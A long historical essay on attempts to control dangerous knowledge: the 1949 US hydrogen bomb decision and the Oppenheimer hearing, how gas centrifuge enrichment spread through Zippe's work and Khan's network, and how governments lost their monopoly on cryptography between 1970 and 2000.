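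Once ignition worked, the size of the explosion would have no natural upper limit, because designers could keep adding deuterium, which was cheap. The advisers expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles. They considered it useful only against whole populations. Smaller versions were possible but seemed to offer no saving over ordinary atomic bombs.

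All eight hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce it. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment. They wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its existing stock of atomic bombs. They hoped that American restraint would set an example and limit "the totality of war".

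Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more conditional policy. They wanted the president to condemn the Super publicly and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect another power's test, even without inspectors. If a nation broke the pledge, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

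### The case for building it and Truman's decision

Supporters of the Super thought that the Soviet Union would build it whatever the Americans did. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss traced the debate to his own October memorandum and urged Truman to go ahead. He thought that the weapon was feasible, that the Soviet Union was able to build it, and that a Soviet project might already be well advanced. He also thought that moral appeals would not stop a government of atheists. Teller and Lawrence also feared that the Soviet Union would build the weapon first, and they lobbied officials and members of Congress. Four years earlier, Teller had accepted Oppenheimer's advice that scientists should stay out of such politics.

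The two sides disagreed mainly about how dangerous a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb would be. The advisers thought a country with a large atomic arsenal could deter an enemy that had hydrogen bombs. Strauss and Teller believed that getting the bomb second would leave the United States open to intimidation, even if it could still destroy Soviet cities.

Few people could join this argument. When the Atomic Energy Commission sent Truman its divided views in November, its chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote in a letter printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* that the commissioners had not given copies to the secretaries of state and defence, leaving that to the president. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement on what the weapon was and why the United States did not wish to build it. Truman made no such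 disclosure before he decided. *The New York Review of Books* finds that there was no public discussion and no audible complaint about the way Truman decided, and blames habits of secrecy that began during the war and hardened afterwards. The claim about complaints goes too far, since many scientists complained afterwards about the closed process, and some refused to work on the bomb.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). His letter to Lilienthal that day, summarised in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files (2023)*, was more cautious. In it he told the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically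 feasible, and he let the commission and the Department of Defense decide the scale and pace of the work. He also barred further official statements without his approval.

Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying a few days before Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, but the public learned of it only in February, so the confession probably did not determine that decision. It did strengthen the demand for speed, and in March Truman approved a larger and more urgent programme. Lilienthal's Atomic Energy Commission had tried for several years to loosen the secrecy rules, but according to Wellerstein, the shocks of those months ended that effort too.

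### How the advice looks in hindsight

The design that the advisers had considered did not work. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that prospects for the Super at Los Alamos declined within months of Truman's order. New calculations suggested that the design would need far more tritium than expected and might not ignite even then. In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found another approach, in which energy from a fission bomb first compresses the fusion fuel. The United States tested it in November 1952, producing an explosion of about ten megatons, roughly 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

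| The advisers' view in October 1949 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A better than even chance of a working Super within five years | It took three years, with a design that nobody had in 1949 |
| "By no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade | It tested a partly thermonuclear device in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955 |
| An American programme would not deter a Soviet one | It did not |
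| Instruments would probably detect another power's test | American aircraft had picked up traces of the Soviet test of August 1949 |

The advisers were right to warn against a crash programme for the 1949 design, because the programme would have used scarce reactor capacity to make tritium for a design that failed. But their critics can answer that Ulam and Teller found the better idea because Truman had put people to work on the problem. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that the new design was so technically attractive that one could no longer argue against pursuing it. His remark suggests that his opposition had rested partly on doubts about the design, even though in 1949 he signed a statement saying that nobody should ever build the weapon.

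Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way. Soviet physicists had begun serious work on the weapon in 1948, well before Truman's decision. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope that the Soviet Union would follow a good example.

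It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi, whose plan did not depend on Soviet goodwill. The American physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have waited. It had a growing atomic arsenal, and in November 1952 it tested a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union found its own version of the compression design only in 1954, after the American hydrogen bomb test had shown that much larger explosions were possible. Without that test, the Soviet bomb might have come later.

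The pledge's weak point was that a test comes at the end of a secret programme, so the United States might not have discovered a violation until its rival was several years ahead. Washington would have had to keep its own research going, which Moscow might have seen as preparation to break the pledge. Truman never made the offer, so nobody knows how Stalin, or the men who succeeded him in March 1953, would have answered it.

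### The Oppenheimer hearing

Dissenters began to suffer for their views soon after the war. Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilárd and asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilárd had passed secrets to the British government, but he found nothing useful. Most of the petition's other signers were less prominent, and few of them continued in weapons work. Some could not get security clearance, and others did not want to do such work. Two lists in the government's file on the petition sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible, though the lists alone do not prove it.

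In a November 1946 letter, Groves warned Lilienthal that he had cleared some people the project needed despite doubts about their loyalty, and he recommended removing them. Wellerstein thinks Groves probably had Szilárd in mind but not Oppenheimer. The letter came up again in 1954, at the hearing on whether Oppenheimer could keep his clearance.

By then Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. The charges against Oppenheimer included his old communist connections, which Groves had known about when he appointed him, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer tried to argue that the 1949 advice had not been a permanent rejection of the bomb. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, read him its statement that nobody should ever produce the weapon and asked whether that meant opposing only a crash programme. Oppenheimer conceded, "No. It opposed the program," according to TIME's *The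 Oppenheimer Case*. Robb also challenged his claim that the advisers had been surprisingly unanimous. Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands.

The hearing board called Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June the commission agreed by four votes to one. The commission's majority cited his character and associations and denied that it was punishing him for his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. That denial is hard to accept in full, since the charges had included his opinion and Robb had questioned him about it at length. In 2022 the US energy secretary vacated the decision, calling the process flawed. For scientists in the 1950s, the hearing meant that honest advice they gave in a secret committee could be used against them years later, when their opponents were in charge.

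### When dissent moved policy

Scientific eminence did not decide these disputes. The most famous scientists mostly accepted the May-Johnson bill, but less famous colleagues defeated it. In 1949 eight of the government's most distinguished advisers opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but the president overruled them within three months.

The campaign of 1945–46 had advantages over the other efforts. Scientists could speak openly, and outside organisations could help because Congress had to vote. McMahon offered a complete alternative, so legislators could reject one bill without leaving atomic energy ungoverned. Earlier in 1945, scientists had to rely on the officials they were criticising to pass on their reports and petitions. In 1949 the advisers could reach the president, but secrecy kept them from finding public allies, while Strauss and Teller had supporters in Congress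 and the military. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly conclude from this period that technical experts can shape policy but need political skill to do so.

The scientists' requests also differed. Supporting a civilian commission did not mean giving up any advantage over the Soviet Union, because it could build as many bombs as an army one. Franck, Szilárd and the advisers of 1949, however, asked the government to hold back a weapon during a war or just after a rival's first test. The McMahon bill offers the best comparison, because the same scientists campaigned for its two main aims, civilian control and the free exchange of research, in the same months and with the same allies. Civilian control survived the spy scandal of February 1946, but free exchange, which seemed likely to help a rival, did not.

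## The gas centrifuge and the slow spread of nuclear weapons after 1949

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept American methods of enriching uranium secret, even from Britain. By 1960 the method that most worried officials in Washington was the gas centrifuge, which American scientists had abandoned during the war. A team of German and Austrian specialists had since made it work in the Soviet Union, and European companies were about to develop it commercially. The centrifuge eventually made it feasible for many countries to produce bomb material, but few of them built a bomb.

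### A plant that is easy to hide

Making the fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp point out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed, so the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many in a cascade. The process can make fuel for power stations at low enrichment and material for bombs at high enrichment. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015) describes a closed briefing for Congress in 1960, at which an official explained that a cascade built for fuel could make bomb material after "changing the plumbing".

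After the war the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces gas through porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. In February 1960 Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts. A diffusion plant needed hundreds of megawatts, perhaps thousands.

Low power use also makes a centrifuge plant harder to find. Wellerstein, in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), recalls that the CIA once spent months studying a magazine photograph of a Soviet electrical station. The analysts found that a great deal of power was going to a place they could not identify, which led them to an unknown diffusion plant. A centrifuge plant in a modest building gives no such clue. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge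 Proliferation risk* (2012), the commission's staff judged centrifuges slightly more attractive than plutonium-producing reactors to a country seeking a bomb, partly because reactors were harder to hide and needed more uranium.

### From Virginia to the Soviet Union and back

The Manhattan Project at first preferred centrifuges. In 1941 it gave them nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, but it put all the work in the laboratory of one physicist, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. His machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT whose history of the centrifuge Wellerstein reviews, argues that Beams failed because his preliminary design was poor. The solutions that later made centrifuges reliable mostly dated from around 1900. Wellerstein calls Kemp's conclusion bold. If Kemp is right, one laboratory's failure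 misled the Americans much as Bothe's graphite measurement had misled the Germans.

At the end of the war the Soviet Union took scientists and whole laboratories from Germany and Austria. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, was in a detention camp until the summer of 1946, when he joined a group under the German physicist Max Steenbeck at an institute in Sukhumi, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. By the early 1950s the group had a simple centrifuge that ran reliably. American intelligence was slow to learn of it. A former prisoner who had apparently worked with the group in the late 1940s told the CIA that one of his colleagues doubted that centrifuges would ever be useful in industry. The CIA wrote up the interview in 1955, after the group had solved the main problems.

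Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956. At a conference the next year, he realised how far the Soviet team was ahead of everyone in the West. The Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington to describe the work, then hired him in 1958 to repeat it at Beams's university in Virginia. The Soviet Union lost its lead by releasing a man who had helped build its centrifuge. The United States did little to guard the knowledge it gained. Zippe's project in Virginia was unclassified, and Wellerstein found his progress reports on a Department of Energy website more than 50 years later.

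### Classifying what people had already published

American officials had tried to stop the spread of centrifuges once before. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn from Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on centrifuges for the Nazi government. It also openly asked the occupying powers for permission to buy three small machines from a German firm. The Brazilians assured James Conant, then the American high commissioner in Germany, that they did not want a bomb. The machines would have needed many years to make enough material for a bomb. The State Department opposed the sale anyway, and the Allies refused permission. Brazil bought its centrifuges a few years later, after the occupation ended.

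Union Carbide's 1960 study made the problem look much more serious. It concluded that building a small secret plant "would not be too difficult", and estimated how long different kinds of country would take. In 1964 the company revised its estimates:

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with some knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
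| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The commission wanted to classify new work on centrifuges, but this would achieve little if the Germans and Dutch continued to publish theirs. American officials believed West Germany had the most extensive programme in the world. In July 1960 a delegation visited Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for secrecy. The historian Machiel Kleemans notes how much the relationship had changed since 1946, when the Netherlands and Norway were asking the United States for classified information.

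Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, had warned that the plan would cause "terrible problems". West Germany had promised not to have nuclear weapons, and secret nuclear research would make its neighbours suspicious. German companies might also suspect the United States of protecting its own sales of reactor fuel, with some reason, since John McCone, the commission's chairman, suggested flooding the market with cheap American fuel to discourage newcomers. A senior German diplomat proposed that scientists regulate themselves instead, much as American physicists had done in 1940.

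To the Americans' surprise, the German government was willing to classify new work, but German law allowed this only if the British and Dutch did the same. By early 1961 the four governments had reached what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement". Groth had told the Americans that he disliked state secrecy, but his objection made no difference.

The trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* reported the confidential talks in Bonn that August, and in October the story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Burr writes that the press coverage made the potential of centrifuges better known around the world, which was the opposite of what the negotiators wanted.

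The four governments also knew they were imposing secrecy late. British experts pointed out that anyone could use published research to build inefficient centrifuges that would still produce bomb material. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, thought secrecy might still help because the Germans had published their theory and data but not all their practical know-how. When a senator asked how secret the technique could be if the Soviet Union already had it, McCone agreed that this was a fair question. He doubted that anyone could control the technique, but thought control was "worth trying". Charles Sullivan of the State Department described a more modest aim to the committee: "What we are trying to classify are any further developments."

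Wellerstein argues that the American decision mainly restricted Americans, while Europeans could pursue the technology more freely. That was true in early 1960, but it overlooks the agreement that followed. A stronger objection is that the agreement protected only improvements to a machine whose basic principles were already public. Union Carbide's 1964 figures suggest that without any knowledge of the American work, an industrial country would need three more years and an intermediate one two more. Secrecy could therefore still delay other countries somewhat, but it could not restore the situation before Zippe's work in Virginia.

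The United States closely guarded its own improvements to the centrifuge. By late 1966, only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. Secrecy proved weaker in Europe, where companies were preparing to build centrifuges in large numbers.

### Khan's theft and his customers

West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop centrifuges together, so that they could make fuel for power stations without depending on the United States. Their companies founded Urenco the next year. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he got access to classified designs, and in 1975 he left for Pakistan, which had decided to seek a bomb about three years earlier. A veteran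 of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that Khan had seen so much because the Dutch partner was in a hurry to install a German machine.

Khan and his colleagues needed equipment as well as the stolen designs, and they bought it through secret purchasing networks. Much of it also had civilian uses. The United States and its allies tried to stop them, but according to the National Security Archive, the effort was half-hearted because the Cold War took priority. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

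Khan's network also sold what it had learned. Iran later told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had obtained centrifuge blueprints through a foreign intermediary in about 1987. According to Burr, the first deliveries were apparently of low quality, and better designs followed in the late 1990s. Experts disagree about whether this help gave Iran a real head start, and the ruined centrifuges show that its technicians still had much to learn. The network's dealings with North Korea are less well documented. Khan reportedly admitted sending designs and a few assembled machines, but in 2004 China still doubted that North Korea had an enrichment programme.

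Libya bought the most complete package. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, and it later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. Deliveries had begun when Libya gave up its programme in December 2003. Inspectors who arrived the following month found components, supporting equipment and a precision workshop still in their boxes.

Khan was not the only person to leak Urenco's technology. At least two experts from a German company that worked with Urenco gave Iraq blueprints and advice. The Dutch had tightened security in the late 1970s, after Khan's theft, but Germany did not discover its own leaks until the early 1990s.

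### Small teams with modest means

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, disputes the impression left by the Khan affair that theft and smuggling are the main dangers. He argues that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge from the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls cover. In a passage Milan quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp says that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit into a school cafeteria, cost perhaps $20 million in 2014 and run on one diesel generator, whereas enrichment had once consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

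Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Peter Jenkins, in a commentary on the article, instead says that 13 of 20 states had no outside help. A small team also succeeded in the United States, where Union Carbide followed its 1960 study with a project in which no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and run a cascade within 15 months. That was much faster than the company had estimated for foreign countries, although the team could draw on Zippe's results and on American industry.

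The countries in Kemp's count that built centrifuges without outside help could still have read the open literature, including Zippe's reports. The count therefore shows how little secrecy achieves after publication, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the United States had classified Zippe's work in 1958. The count also leaves out any government that looked at the obstacles and never started.

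Libya, an apparent counterexample to Kemp's argument, had money, designs and finished machines but never enriched any uranium for a bomb. Kemp's explanation, given to MIT News in *3 Questions*, is that a state must know how to run a research programme, and Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. He accepts that technology controls make the internal weaknesses of such countries worse. The controls also make it harder for them to get high-performance centrifuges and to pursue other routes to a bomb.

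### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, discusses this forecast in Asterisk. A month before Kennedy's warning, a secret study had named eight countries that might get nuclear weapons by 1973. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually did, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. Today there are nine nuclear states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

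The forecasters assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, but he was generalising from three countries. Kemp puts the end of the technical barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, yet only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since India's test in 1974. If technical difficulty had been the main obstacle, the weapons should have spread faster as it fell. Robichaud and Kemp both conclude that most states could have built a bomb and decided not to. About two dozen keep some of the necessary capability as a hedge.

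Low demand still needs explaining, because about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on. Alliances partly explain why demand fell. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up the idea, and the Soviet Union suppressed it among its own allies. This explanation fits West Germany and Japan well, but Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies, and Sweden gave up its plans without belonging to any alliance.

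Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though without a deadline. The others agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. A state that feared its neighbour's bomb more than it wanted its own had good reason to sign, provided the neighbour did too.

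The Non-Proliferation Treaty had little force at first. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out, and Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. Nearly every country has since joined, but this does not show how many bombs the treaty prevented, since the states least interested in nuclear weapons had the least to lose by signing. Jenkins offers better evidence. By his count in 2014, only nine states were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a bomb. North Korea is hard to fit into that record, because inspectors discovered in the 1990s that it had secretly extracted plutonium, and it later built nuclear weapons.

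The treaty also leaves members free to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a patient government can come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. Under the basic inspection agreement, states declare which sites and materials the IAEA may check. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the agency introduced stricter inspections, but only for states that choose to accept them.

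Export controls became much tighter after India's test, when the main suppliers agreed on a list of goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. Khan's purchases show that a determined buyer could get round them. Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get a bomb, and added expense and difficulty were unlikely to deter him. Controls mattered more to undecided governments. For a country with a reliable ally and no nuclear-armed enemy, a few extra years of work and the risk of sanctions could make the project unattractive.

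Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek nuclear weapons, without abolishing controls. But he may undervalue delay. Libya became interested in enrichment in the early 1980s and had no working plant when it gave up some 20 years later. Its own disorganisation caused much of that delay, and controls probably added to it. By 2003 its government was willing to negotiate the programme away, which would have been much harder to achieve if Libya had already had a bomb.

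## How governments lost their monopoly on cryptography, 1970–2000

Export controls could slow a centrifuge programme because a country that had the designs still needed special parts and a plant to put them in. Governments have much less to control in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. A new method is mathematics, and once a programmer turns it into software, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. Until the 1970s, secret agencies did nearly all the advanced work in the United States and Britain. The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign messages and protects American ones, and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does the same for Britain. By 2000, anyone with a computer could download strong encryption.

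### How public-key encryption works

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages traditionally had to share a secret key first, perhaps by courier. Giving every pair in a group of 1,000 people its own key would take 499,500 keys. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) saw the need to share keys in advance as a barrier to doing business over computer networks, because companies with no previous contact could not wait for a courier. They proposed giving each person two keys, one public and one secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's secret key will decrypt it.

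Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* described a practical way to do this, now known as RSA, and gave a small example. Alice multiplies two prime numbers, 47 and 59, and publishes the product, 2773, together with the number 17. Bob wants to send her the letters IT, which become 0920 if A is 01 and B is 02. He raises 920 to the 17th power, divides by 2773 and sends the remainder, 948. Alice raises 948 to the power of 157, divides by 2773 and gets back 920 as the remainder. She can work out 157 from the two primes, because 17 × 157 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (47 − 1) × (59 − 1). An eavesdropper could also work it out by factoring 2773 into 47 and 59, which is easy with a number this small. For a 200-digit product, Rivest and colleagues estimated that factoring by the fastest method they knew would take 3.8 billion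 years at a million steps a second.

### The same discovery in secret and in public

James Ellis of GCHQ was the first to realise that people could communicate secretly without sharing a secret key beforehand. In the 1960s, as he recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, the armed forces struggled to manage huge numbers of these keys. Like everyone else, Ellis assumed the keys were necessary, until he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report. It described a telephone system in which the recipient hides the caller's voice by adding noise to the line, then subtracts the noise. Ellis wondered whether written messages could be protected in a similar way, and in bed one night he found a proof that they could.

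His proof used tables of numbers too large for anyone to build, and he left the search for a practical method to colleagues who knew more number theory. Cocks (1973) supplied one, a special case of RSA, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. Malcolm Williamson later found a simple way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

Diffie and Hellman, at Stanford, and Ralph Merkle, working independently of them, reached the same idea without access to classified work. Diffie and Hellman published the same key exchange that Williamson had found, but they had no practical public-key cipher. Rivest (2026) recalls in *On the growth of cryptography* that, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he and Shamir proposed many candidates and Adleman broke most of them before the three found RSA in April 1977.

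The dates of the reports give GCHQ's lead:

| Discovery | GCHQ report | First open paper | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest and colleagues, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, manuscript of June 1976 | None |

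The first lead may have been up to a year shorter, because Diffie and Hellman presented parts of their work at a workshop in June 1975. GCHQ's lead in the last entry was probably longer than shown, since Ellis writes that Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up.

GCHQ hid even the fact that public-key encryption was possible, but outsiders discovered it within a few years without a leak, ending the British lead. GCHQ kept its own work secret until December 1997, a month after Ellis died, when it began publishing its old papers. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

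### Warnings, secrecy orders and grants

The NSA considered the Stanford technique classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). But no law gave the agency the kind of control over cryptography that the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear research. Diffie and Landau (2002) describe the NSA's attempt to get this "born classified" control as a dramatic failure.

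In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that publishing research on cryptography could break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the agency's director the day Meyer wrote, denied that it was trying to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Mitchel Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

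Hellman and two students, Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought presenting the papers was legal and promised that the university would defend Hellman, but added that if he lost, "we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer advised the students not to speak, because a long court case would do more harm to someone starting a career. They stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government did nothing.

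The government could be more forceful with inventors. When George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reasons or time limit and did not tell him how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

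The NSA could also influence research more quietly, through grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American basic research, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. The NSA had raised no objection to the grant that led to RSA, because Rivest's proposal was so general that the agency's reviewers "did not spot the threat". In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing new work by Adleman and Rivest could harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the work itself. Adleman feared that his research would end up classified. The NSF funded both men, but Adleman had to report any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different ones for Rivest.

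### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Inman had good reasons to worry. Foreign governments could adopt published methods that the NSA could not break, or learn from the literature that their own codes were weak. American codes were also at risk, because the armed forces kept their equipment for decades, and a theoretical advance could make it unsafe long before they could replace it. In 1982 they were still using some machines from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

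Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, first sought a law on cryptography modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted less military control over research. In January 1979 he warned in a public speech that unrestricted publication could damage American intelligence, and he asked researchers to discuss the problem with him. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up a nine-member study group that included the computer scientist George Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer.

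The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Its voluntary system worked as follows:

1. Authors sent a paper to the NSA at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
2. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and explained its reasons as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser.
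4. The author and the journal could ignore the result.

Davida alone voted against the plan. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. By 1982 the NSA had examined about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. These figures are weak evidence that the review protected much, because researchers did not have to submit their papers, and the NSA itself feared that a major breakthrough would escape review. Physicists had accepted stricter review in 1940, but they feared a German bomb, while the cryptographers thought they were solving a civilian problem.

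The review lasted about a decade and, according to Inman, broke down as uses for cryptography multiplied. Davida's fear of compulsory review did not come true, but the episode gave researchers more contact with the NSA, which started its own programme of unclassified grants.

The NSA had more success influencing commercial products than restricting academic papers. In the 1970s it persuaded IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and businesses used widely. IBM's design had a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56, which left an attacker with only 1/256 as many keys to try as a 64-bit key would have. Hellman and Diffie campaigned unsuccessfully for a longer key. In his 1979 speech, Inman said it was totally false that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Corrigan-Gibbs calls this denial misleading at best.

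### Code as a munition

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that brought public-key encryption to ordinary computer users. He was reacting to a Senate bill that urged companies to make sure the government could read encrypted messages when the law allowed it. Other people put PGP on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it to a foreigner without a licence was a crime. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

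US export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but classed a floppy disk with the same code as a munition. MIT Press then published the code of PGP as a book. Foreign programmers could scan such books and run the software.

Export rules still had a large effect on companies. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys had no more than 40 bits. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare computers to break a message protected by Netscape's export software in eight days. American companies complained that they had to either make two versions of a product or sell everyone the weak one, while foreign competitors offered stronger encryption.

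The police also had a strong argument for access, because a court-authorised wiretap on a kidnapper or a drug dealer is useless if they cannot decipher the calls. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip for telephones. Its 80-bit key would protect users much better than the Data Encryption Standard did. Each chip also had a permanent key, split between two government agencies. When a call began, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority could get both halves from the agencies, use the permanent key to recover the call's key, and listen in.

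In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that users could keep Clipper's encryption while blocking police access. The receiving chip checked the block of data meant for the police with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took an average of about 42 minutes on the device Blaze tested. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the block would be useless to the police. A more basic problem was that Clipper was voluntary, and few people bought the telephones that used it. Criminals could choose another product, and foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones to which the American government held the keys.

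Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is a way of communicating ideas. A district court agreed, and in May 1999 so did a federal appeals court, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the export rules before the rehearing took place.

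From January 2000, companies could export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. People could put source code on the internet if they notified the government.

### Why control failed

By 1977 the NSA could no longer keep the central idea secret, because several groups had found it independently and their universities were willing to defend them. A column in *Scientific American* that August offered readers the report on RSA, and 7,000 people requested it. Businesses then became a large group of users with no connection to espionage. Inman had thought that only governments and drug dealers wanted encryption. On a visit to California he learned that researchers wanted to protect commercial computers, a need the NSA had not noticed.

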